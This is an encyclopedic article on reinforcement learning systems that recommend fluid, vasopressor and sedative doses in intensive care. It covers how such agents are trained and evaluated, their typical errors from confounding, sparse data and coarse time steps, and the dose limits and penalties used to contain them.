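# Automation bias and delayed correction when reinforcement learning systems direct intensive care treatment

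## How reinforcement learning chooses treatment in intensive care

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software to choose a sequence of actions that maximizes total reward. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied it to the records of intensive care patients to work out how much fluid, blood-pressure drug or sedative a patient should get and how to set a ventilator. Nearly all of them present the result as an advisory system, whose recommendations have no effect until a clinician acts on them. The same software could also control infusion pumps autonomously, giving each dose unless a clinician stops it. Such systems raise concerns about automation bias, the habit of giving an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants, and delayed correction, in which a harmful automated treatment, or a faulty rule behind many treatments, may continue for a long time before anyone successfully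 reverses it. How much either matters depends on how the software chooses a dose and how good that dose is, and most research on these questions concerns sepsis.

### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. In its severe form, septic shock, blood pressure stays too low even after the patient receives intravenous fluid. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a study of accountability for medical software. Clinicians monitor mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. They raise it mainly with intravenous fluid, which increases the volume of blood in circulation, and vasopressors such as noradrenaline (norepinephrine), which narrow the blood vessels. Traditionally, they aim for a MAP above 65 mmHg,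 give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and then start a vasopressor if the shock persists.

Too much of either treatment does harm. Excess fluid leaks into the lungs and other tissues, and a high vasopressor dose can severely reduce blood flow to the fingers or gut. Nobody has settled the right balance. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) notes that randomized trials have found no difference in outcome between generous and sparing use of fluid. Trials comparing higher and lower blood-pressure targets have not shown a difference in deaths either. The choice may hardly matter within the usual range, or some patients may gain from more fluid while others lose, so that the effects cancel in the average. RL researchers are counting on the second explanation. Anthony Gordon, an intensive care specialist who helped to build the best-known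 system, told IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* that guidelines describe what is good to do on average. The trials alone cannot show whether tailoring treatment to individual patients would do better.

A doctor usually prescribes the drug and sets a target, such as a MAP of 65 to 70 mmHg, and the bedside nurse titrates, turning the pump up or down in small steps to keep the patient at that target. The details vary between hospitals. In the simulation described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked each intensive care doctor to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A system that issues a dose every hour, or every four hours, therefore does part of the doctor's job, but the nurse is still likely to be the first to see the patient respond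 badly to the dose.

### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), a review of 21 early studies, explains RL terms in clinical language. The *state* describes the patient's condition at one moment using the available measurements, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. An *action* is a treatment decision, such as a dose. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened next. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and the *agent* is the trained system that applies it. The review compares a policy to a clinical protocol that takes in more detail about the individual patient. Sixteen of the 21 studies dealt with drug dosing.

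The agent's goal is the total reward over the whole course of treatment, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. This total is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 1 the distant future counts almost fully, and with γ at 0 only the next step counts. To compare actions, the software estimates a Q-value for each pair of state and action. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. One common method, Q-learning, starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them each time it meets a recorded step in which action a in state s brought reward r and led to a new state s′:

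Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term with "max" is the value of the best action in the new state. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is corrected in each update.

A toy patient makes this concrete. There are two states, low pressure and adequate pressure, and each hour there are two actions, to hold the vasopressor dose or to raise it. An hour that begins with adequate pressure earns 1 point. Every increase in dose costs 1 point, for the harm that extra drug does. A raise turns low pressure into adequate pressure by the next hour, a hold leaves it low, and adequate pressure stays adequate either way. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. Suppose the software has so far put the value of holding at adequate pressure at 4 (the best option there) and the value of raising at low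 pressure at 0. Now it meets a record in which the pressure was low, a nurse raised the dose and the pressure recovered. The reward was −1, so the bracket comes to −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 2.6. Half of that is 1.3, which becomes the new value of raising at low pressure. After enough passes through records that cover all four pairs, the values settle:

| State | Hold the dose | Raise the dose |
|---|---|---|
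| Low pressure | 7.2 | 8 |
| Adequate pressure | 10 | 9 |

The best policy is the sensible one of raising the dose when pressure is low and holding it otherwise. But this result depends on γ and the penalty for raising the dose, neither of which comes from patient data. With γ at 0, the agent would consider only the immediate penalty, which is 1 point for raising the dose and nothing for holding it, so it would leave the pressure low forever. With γ at 0.9, it would do the same if the designers had set the penalty for a raise above 9 points. Real systems have many more states, but their best policies also depend on numbers like these.

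### Learning from records

Software can lose a million games while learning to play Go, but nobody can let it try doses at random on people in shock. Medical RL therefore uses offline learning, which means training on records of past treatment without experimenting on patients. If clinicians had always raised the dose at low pressure, the records would hold no case of the alternative, and the 7.2 in the table would be a guess. The records can also mislead through confounding. A nurse may raise the dose because the patient's skin looks mottled, which nobody enters in the record. Such patients die more often, so in the data the higher dose appears to have killed them. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats this as the field's core problem: the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the data only partly capture.

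The same difficulty arises when researchers evaluate the finished policy. They use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the average return patients would have had under the new policy from records of patients treated by clinicians. A standard technique is importance sampling. For each step of a patient's stay, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that clinicians would choose it in that state. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight, and the estimate is the average of the patients' returns after each is multiplied by its weight. Analysts usually use *weighted* importance sampling, which also divides the weights by their average. This makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias.

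The weights can become very unequal. Suppose a policy chooses one of 25 doses 99% of the time and splits the other 1% evenly among the rest. If clinicians gave the policy's usual dose in half of such cases, each step of agreement nearly doubles the patient's weight, and ten in a row multiply it by more than 900. A single step in which the clinician gave another, equally common dose divides the weight by more than a thousand. A few patients who happened to receive roughly what the software would have ordered may therefore determine most of the estimate, while patients whose doctors chose differently have almost no effect on it.

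The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by intensive care doctors, points out that those neglected patients are probably the difficult ones. The software may also do badly with them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The advice improved on the original decisions overall but performed significantly worse in complex cases. The method also cannot expose an error that training and test data share, such as the timing mistake that Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports in most RL papers on sepsis.

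### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the system that made the field known, an agent for dosing fluids and vasopressors, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, from vital signs to other illnesses. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar condition, which served as the states. For the actions, the researchers divided the fluid volume in each step into five bands, one of them zero, and did the same with the highest vasopressor dose, which gave 25 possible combinations.

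The reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Survival added 100 points at the end of the record, and death subtracted 100. With γ at 0.99 and at most 18 steps, this final score kept about 84% of its weight even at the first decision. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defended this choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics. They argued that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, and that treatments that improve such short-term readings have sometimes worsened survival. That is a fair point, but the choice leaves the software with a single score for evaluating up to 18 decisions.

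To find the policy, the team counted how often each action had led from one state to another, dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed which action in each state had the highest expected return. They repeated this with 500 different groupings of the data and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit. In the test hospitals, weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's value at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients would have received a vasopressor 30% of the time under the policy, compared with 17% in practice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

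That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because patients who are easy to treat may both get standard doses and survive. Jeter and colleagues also questioned the estimated values, observing that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the clinicians under the same method of evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the estimate for a no-drug policy rests only on patients who needed no drugs, who are the healthiest, and that their own agent could not have benefited in this way because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Their answer removes one specific concern about the agent but does little to defend the method, which can evidently rank withholding drugs above giving them when the estimate rests on unusually healthy patients.

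The team had limited the agent to actions that clinicians took fairly often, but this safeguard against odd recommendations was also looser than it may appear. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, so in the other 237 the agent favoured an action that 5% of patients or fewer had received. The four-hour interval was also long for drugs that act within minutes. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that it was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. They wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use as a medical device.

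### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Later studies have addressed narrower decisions. When noradrenaline is not enough, doctors may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but guidelines are vague about when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The study covered 14,453 patients with septic shock in 232 American hospitals. The researchers trained the agent on 3,608 patients from California, held out 628 more Californians for a first check, and then tested the rule it learned on 10,217 patients from three outside datasets.

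According to The Bottom Line, the agent lost 20 points if a patient died and earned 1 for each hour the patient survived. It also earned 1 point each for a fall in lactate (a sign of poorly supplied tissue), for bringing mean arterial pressure up to 65 mmHg and for a reduced noradrenaline dose, and 3 points for a fall in the SOFA score, which grades organ failure from 0 to 24. The Bottom Line's reviewer calculated that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44.

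In the outside datasets the rule would have changed practice a good deal:

| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). They also needed kidney replacement therapy less often, but mechanical ventilation just as often. Weighted importance sampling estimated an advantage of 31 reward points for the rule (15 to 52). In the 628 Californians, the estimated advantage was 15 points (−48 to 129), which is compatible with no benefit.

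Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether the 0.81 could reflect a spurious association. They tested, for example, whether agreement with the rule was associated with dying in odd rather than even hours, and their checks found no spurious associations. But they also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both rule-following care and survival by a ratio of about 1.46. Such a factor is plausible because the data omit the source of the infection and how soon doctors drained or removed it. Like the toy patient example above, the result was also sensitive to modelling choices. It lost statistical significance when the researchers lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, when they used two-hour steps and when they gave the parts of the reward equal weight.

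The study also compared the rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin once noradrenaline exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and these did worse than the clinicians. All three start vasopressin only once shock is severe or prolonged, so the comparison cannot show whether the apparent benefit comes from tailoring treatment to the patient or merely from starting sooner. Peltan and colleagues have since tested starting sooner in a randomized trial, reported in HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026). They assigned hospitals to recommend vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. Among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, which the investigators did not consider a reduction.

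Imperfect adherence will have reduced the difference between the trial's groups, but the gap between the median doses at which vasopressin began, 0.14 and 0.34, was still fairly similar to the gap between the OVISS rule and ordinary practice. Although the trial did not test the rule itself, it weakens the simplest explanation for the 0.81. The case for OVISS now depends mostly on the claim that the agent picks the right patient and the right hour.

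### How far the systems have come

Researchers are still extending this work using old records. Members of the OVISS group moved on to dosing two vasopressors at once. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) was meant to answer practitioners who doubt that the doses such software proposes can be carried out. VentPilot, an agent for ventilator settings that appeared in October 2026, drew on the records of 4,296 adults. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Korean hospital and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. These are associations, as Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) stresses, because nobody had assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

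Trials of decision support in general give some idea of what to expect from a proper test. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomized trials with about 100,000 patients, five of AI and five of other computerized support. In eight, the support improved some aspect of the care process, such as how early staff recognized deterioration or how closely they kept to a protocol. Only two reported fewer deaths, and both tested warning systems, one for sepsis and one for deterioration, which do not choose doses. The reviewers also complained that trial reports often gave too little detail about how people and software had worked together, so even the successful trials may reveal little about automation bias.

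Non-exhaustive searches in December 2026 found no prospective trial in which an RL system guided or set the treatment of intensive care patients. The OVISS researchers planned to take their model into real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* (2025). Outside intensive care, RL has already been used with patients, in advice on insulin injections and in messages that encourage people to take their medicines. There is more time to correct a bad suggestion in those uses than a bad vasopressor dose.

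The AI Clinician has come closer to bedside use than most such systems. Its first hospital study, XP1, was planned to run in shadow mode, using real patient data without influencing care. Imperial College London's registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, lists a planned enrolment of about 15 patients in two NHS trusts. Off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed the AI Clinician's recommendations for batches of patient data with names removed. The college appears not to have published the results.

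Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the second study, XP2, which was to put the agent on dedicated computers beside real patients in four London units, with 64 participants. Only doctors would use it at first, because they write the prescriptions; studies with nurses would follow. The aim was to see whether the system could run in a working unit, in preparation for a large randomized trial. At each evaluation a doctor would judge whether the suggested dose was appropriate, too high or too low, and whether to change the prescription because of it. Doctors would also report whether they would intervene if the dose were given automatically, which bears directly on autonomous control. Data collection was due to end in June 2023. The sponsor last updated the registry entry on 28 February 2023, the planned starting date, and by June 2026 the registry listed the study's status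 as unknown.

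## Errors in learned treatment policies and the limits that contain them

A clinician who checks an RL agent's dose needs some idea of what mistakes to expect. These are seldom random, and most arise from which patients received which treatment, what staff recorded, and how researchers divided the records into time steps. Some lead to doses that any intensive care doctor would refuse, while others shift every dose too slightly for anyone at the bedside to notice.

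### Sicker patients and stronger treatment

Confounding by severity is the most basic problem. Imagine 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and a vasopressor that helps everyone a little. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients but to only 20 of the milder ones:

| | Survived with vasopressor | Survived without |
|---|---|---|
| Milder illness | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
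| All patients | 67 of 100 (67%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The drug improves survival in both severely and mildly ill patients, yet treated patients do worse overall. Software that cannot distinguish the two groups would learn to withhold the drug.

Recording severity helps only if the data also show what happens when severely ill patients go without treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, worked with the records of 19,275 sepsis patients and noticed that their agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data therefore contained few examples of minimal treatment for these patients, and a rarely tried option can easily get a higher estimate than one with known bad results.

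Doctors also reduce treatment for reasons unrelated to recovery. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, staff stop the vasopressor, so in the records a very high lactate may precede a lower dose. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested whether agents copy this pattern. They set recorded patients' lactate to each of 15 levels, from low to extremely high, left everything else unchanged and compared the recommended doses. Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises. An agent trained to reproduce clinicians' doses cut treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels. Another, which they designed to ignore past doses and be cautious about treatments missing from the data, raised it by about 10%.

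Standard measures did not reveal the problem. The imitating agent matched clinicians' doses more closely and scored slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4) on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict a policy's return. Ren and Liao attribute the inverted response to comfort care. This is an inference, because the records don't label such care, but the response is equally dangerous whatever its cause.

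### Goals that leave something out

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcomes that matter in intensive care as "sparse, delayed, and difficult to explicitly specify", so designers are tempted to reward something they can measure every hour instead. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) examined the effects of this choice. Using data from 47,144 intensive care stays, they trained two agents to set hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One agent's reward counted only the patient's reported pain, while the other's also counted death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight of pain.

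On average, both policies stayed close to the doses clinicians had given, because training penalized departures from them. They differed in patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy moved towards more opioid and less propofol, a sedative, while the joint policy did the reverse. Patients died more often when clinicians' doses matched the pain-only policy more closely (a rank correlation of 0.119) and less often when they matched the joint policy more closely (−0.316).

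Confounding by severity could produce the 0.119 on its own, because the pain-only policy recommended doses similar to those clinicians already give to patients with more illnesses, who die more often whatever they receive. These figures therefore do not show that the policy would cause deaths. There is stronger evidence that changing the reward altered the treatment of the frailest patients, while both policies still resembled ordinary care on average. A doctor who checked only typical doses would have had little reason to worry about either policy.

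Leaving out possible actions can have a similar effect. When Gottesman's group let an agent decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The agent could identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

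### Rare treatments and hidden facts

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for states in which it recommended treatments that clinicians had rarely given. One such state occurred 632 times in the training data, and the patients' readings in it were mostly normal. Clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours, roughly what it takes to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The agent recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. Only six patients had received that treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 13 died.

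Six survivors out of six is very weak evidence that the aggressive treatment works better. If it made no difference and each patient had the same 92% chance of surviving, all six would survive about 60% of the time. The agent's method did not account for this and rated the aggressive treatment higher because 100% is more than 92%.

In many patient states, the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that clinicians had rarely chosen. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where the recommended treatment had been chosen least often. On average, clinicians had chosen it in 6.4 cases per state, compared with 154.5 for their most common choice. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the AI Clinician recommended one in 87, and at a large dose in 49. Together, the 100 states made up about a quarter of the training data. The AI Clinician's best-known finding, that patients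 should get vasopressors more often than they do, may partly come from samples this small.

Sparse data also make a policy depend on chance. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, from different random starting points, and trained an agent on each grouping. The later agents chose the same treatment as the original one 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found that a sepsis agent using a neural network also changed markedly with the input features, the time step, the reward and the random seed.

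In Ji's examples, the agent also lacked important information about the patients. A woman who passed through the 848 mL state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. X-rays had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were using diuretics to remove it. The agent would have restarted both fluid and vasopressor. Another patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour and later died, after he, his family and his doctors had decided against further aggressive treatment. He survived in every course that the model simulated for him. The variables that the agent received contained little or no information about the operation or the tumour.

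Some facts never reach the record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath. No device logs this loss, so the recorded fluid balance is unreliable, and the software may recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much. Treatments can also go unrecorded. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared three fluid policies using 500 sepsis stays. A standard method could not clearly separate them, but the result changed once the analysis allowed for unrecorded treatments. Clinicians have their clearest advantage over the software when information is missing from the record, because they can read the notes and look at the patient.

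### Time steps that reverse cause and effect

Most sepsis agents receive the patient's data in four-hour blocks, and researchers must decide which measurements describe the patient before a dose. If they use the block in which staff gave the dose, some measurements were taken after the dose, and the agent learns from information it would not have at the bedside. The recommended remedy is to use the previous block.

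That remedy creates a new problem because it can make a cause look like an effect. Suppose a patient's glucose rises at 10:10 and a nurse increases the insulin at 10:24. If the block runs from 8:00 to 12:00, the nurse appears to have reacted to the glucose level between 4:00 and 8:00, and the high reading that prompted the increase appears to be its result.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for reversals of cause and effect in data from 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. When clinicians raised the insulin after a high glucose reading, they did so within 14 minutes half the time, so the reading and the response usually fell in the same time block. Grouping the data into blocks reversed cause and effect in more than 70% of these pairs, and longer blocks reversed more of them. The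 study did not examine vasopressors, but nurses also respond quickly to falling blood pressure, so the same processing could make it look as if the drug had lowered the pressure.

The researchers tested whether this affects treatment in a simulated trial, using a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They trained three algorithms on the model's records, either unprocessed or cut into regular time steps, and tested the agents on virtual patients not used in training, with gaps of ten minutes to two hours between decisions. Every agent trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on unprocessed records. Yet fitted Q-evaluation on the blocked data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved.

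The 60% figure from the diabetes simulation should not be applied to sepsis, because the simulated patients had few variables and the gaps between decisions were random, whereas real staff step in sooner when a patient gets worse. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, though not under every training method. But Sun and Tang had to judge the policies by off-policy evaluation on records similarly divided into time steps, so they could not check for the kind of false optimism found in the diabetes simulation.

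Coarse time steps probably explain another oddity in the AI Clinician. Among the simulated patients whom Ji's rebuilt version discharged alive, 52.8% left while on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors wean patients off the drug and watch them before discharge. But the data gave only the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last step still counted as receiving it. The records also ended after 20 steps, and the processing moved every patient still in the unit directly to a final state of survival or death. The processed data did not distinguish this cutoff from a real discharge, so the model learned to predict sudden discharges at any point in the stay.

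### Which errors a clinician can see

At the bedside, the cause of an error matters less than how the dose looks. Gross misdosing is the easiest error to spot. Examples include giving 848 mL of fluid to a woman whose doctors are trying to remove fluid and, usually, leaving a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg untreated. The chart contains enough information to reject such advice, but doctors may not use it even when they have it.

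A small, persistent bias is much harder to notice. If an agent orders 25 mL more fluid an hour than it should, no single hour looks odd, but the excess comes to 600 mL a day and 1.8 litres over the 72 hours that the AI Clinician covered. The patient's condition may not reveal the error either. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, used about two million hourly records from 33,779 patients to predict how severity scores would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The predictions were almost as accurate when the doses that patients received were left out or shuffled among patients.

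The doses clearly have an effect, since vasopressors raise blood pressure within minutes. Park and colleagues accept that their models may have used the information badly. Still, if the effect of ordinary differences in dose is so hard to find in two million hours of data, a doctor watching one patient overnight is unlikely to find it.

An unusual dose may also be better than standard care. The AI Clinician's advice to give less fluid and more vasopressor might be an improvement that doctors have missed, or it might reflect a few patients who happened to do well. The doctor sees the same numbers on the screen in both cases, and the patient's outcome does not show which explanation is right. Extra vasopressor will probably raise the blood pressure whether or not it helps the patient to survive, and if the patient lives, nobody knows what would have happened on the usual dose.

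Doctors who recommend the usual dose also lack firm evidence, because trials have not established the right balance of fluid and vasopressor. They can check the agent's recommendation only against their own judgement, but the agent can improve on that judgement only by departing from it. Unless doctors accept some unfamiliar doses, the agent can only confirm what they already think, but accepting every plausible dose leaves them with no protection against a small bias in its recommendations.

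A doctor who knows something the software does not, such as a diagnosis of heart failure, has a specific reason to override its advice. Without such a reason, the disagreement alone does not show who is right. Off-policy evaluation cannot reliably settle these cases. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, *Position* (2024) found that random policies sometimes outperformed RL policies, depending on the reward and the evaluation method.

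### Limits on the agent

Designers can stop some errors before a clinician has to, most simply by limiting the dose and how fast it may change. If the software may raise a vasopressor by at most 0.05 µg/kg/min each hour, a faulty jump from 0.05 to 0.45 would take eight hours, which gives staff time to notice. But a patient whose blood pressure collapses might need the higher dose at once and would face the same delay. A rate limit is therefore safest where a delay would do little harm, or where reaching the limit alerts someone.

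The right limit also depends on how easily staff can undo the treatment. They can turn down a vasopressor within minutes but cannot readily remove a litre of fluid. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that an action should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible it is. By the same reasoning, an agent supported by weak evidence should have less freedom with fluid than with vasopressors.

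A designer can also forbid particular actions. Sun and Tang estimated how likely clinicians were to give each dose in a given state, and during training they excluded doses below a set probability. The AI Clinician had a weaker rule that required at least five recorded cases of an action. In Ji and colleagues' reconstruction of it, excluding actions that clinicians had chosen at most 1% of the time in a given state would have removed the agent's first choice in 15 states, including the one where it recommended 848 mL.

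A penalty in the reward discourages an action but does not ban it. The agent will still choose the action if the expected benefit is larger than the penalty. The penalty's effect therefore depends on its size and on how accurately the agent estimates the benefit.

Finally, the system can leave the decision to clinicians when its recommendation is uncertain. For example, developers can train several agents on different samples of the records and withhold the recommendation when the agents' doses differ too much. This check might well have caught the 848 mL recommendation, since six patients are few enough for different samples to give different answers. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues built a sepsis agent that combines RL with a model of the circulation and quantifies the uncertainty of its results.

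Agents can agree and still be wrong, however. If all the samples include dying patients whose doctors stopped the vasopressor, all the agents may learn to reduce it, and the check will show high confidence. The check would miss reversed cause and effect for the same reason. A strict cutoff would also have a practical drawback if agents agreed as rarely as those in Gottesman's experiment, because it would return most decisions to the clinician.

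### Four hazards and a retrained AI Clinician

Members of the AI Clinician team tested one of these limits, the reward penalty, on their own system. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a poor but available guide to how much fluid the patient has on board. The researchers then counted how often clinicians had made the unsafe choice across 984,269 recorded decision points:

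| Patient's condition | Choice labelled unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| MAP above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| MAP at least 75 and CVP at least 15 mmHg, with more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

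The original agent chose the unsafe option less often than clinicians in three of the hazards. The difference in the third row of the table, which has by far the fewest cases, was not statistically significant. Because there are no agreed exact thresholds for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds and found the same pattern.

They then retrained the agent with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each unsafe choice. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe choices, about 2.2% of decision points, and the original agent made 20,079. The retrained agent made 18,929, which was 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original agent. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because the penalties discouraged it from leaving low blood pressure untreated.

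The decrease is encouraging, but 18,929 is still a large number of choices that the researchers call "obviously" dangerous. The reward may explain why so many remained. In the original AI Clinician, survival and death were 200 points apart, so a penalty of 30 is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, ignoring discounting. The agent will still make an unsafe choice if it estimates that the choice improves the chance of survival by more than that, and an estimate based on six patients can easily be wrong by 15 points. If the agent also gives one recommendation to a whole group of similar patients, the average penalty shrinks. In a group where one patient in five has a MAP below 55, the penalty for giving no treatment averages only 6 points. A filter that blocked the four choices would have reduced the count to zero, although someone would then have to decide what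 the system should do instead.

Festor and colleagues also report that retraining barely reduced performance. Off-policy evaluation scored the original policy at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the clinicians at 0. Some loss was to be expected because the penalties themselves lower the score. But these values are implausible as estimates of survival. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies and 0 that half the patients do, whereas the 2018 study had scored clinicians' care at 56.9. Gottesman's group had already found a similar overestimate. In their data, saving every patient would have earned about 50 points, yet one evaluation method scored their learned policy at about 70. The study by Festor and colleagues therefore shows that a penalty can shift recommendations away from listed hazards, but not how many patients the shift would save or harm.

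### What rules can and cannot cover

Such rules do not help with small biases or with unusual but possibly better doses, where doctors do not already know the safe answer. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), in which two of the researchers describe the project, states a similar condition: the approach works for any RL system "provided researchers can define undesirable behaviour". An extra 25 mL of fluid an hour breaks none of the four rules unless it pushes the total over a threshold. Giving a little more vasopressor than usual to a patient with a MAP of 65 also breaks none of them.

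A rule can exclude a terrible dose even when nobody knows the best one. The ideal amount of fluid for a patient who has already accumulated 10 litres is uncertain, but few doctors would defend another 240 mL an hour if the blood pressure is normal and the central venous pressure is high. The York article compares this to stopping a self-driving car from reversing into a wall, which prevents that particular crash even if the car still drives badly.

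The objection also overlooks that the safe answer may be less settled than the rule implies. Clinicians left a MAP below 55 essentially untreated more often than they treated it. Some of these cases were probably oversights, and some involved dying patients whom the researchers had tried to exclude. But clinicians left low pressure untreated more often in patients with lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, so they may have been tolerating it in people who were otherwise fairly well. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for instance when a brain haemorrhage has narrowed the arteries. A hard rule would be wrong for such patients unless the software accounted for the diagnosis.

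Limits learned from data extend protection to cases that no expert has listed beforehand. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) describes an agent that warns when a patient's state passes a safety threshold and advises against high-risk drugs based on their estimated value. However, the estimates come from hospital records, so the same errors that distort a recommended dose can also distort the warning.

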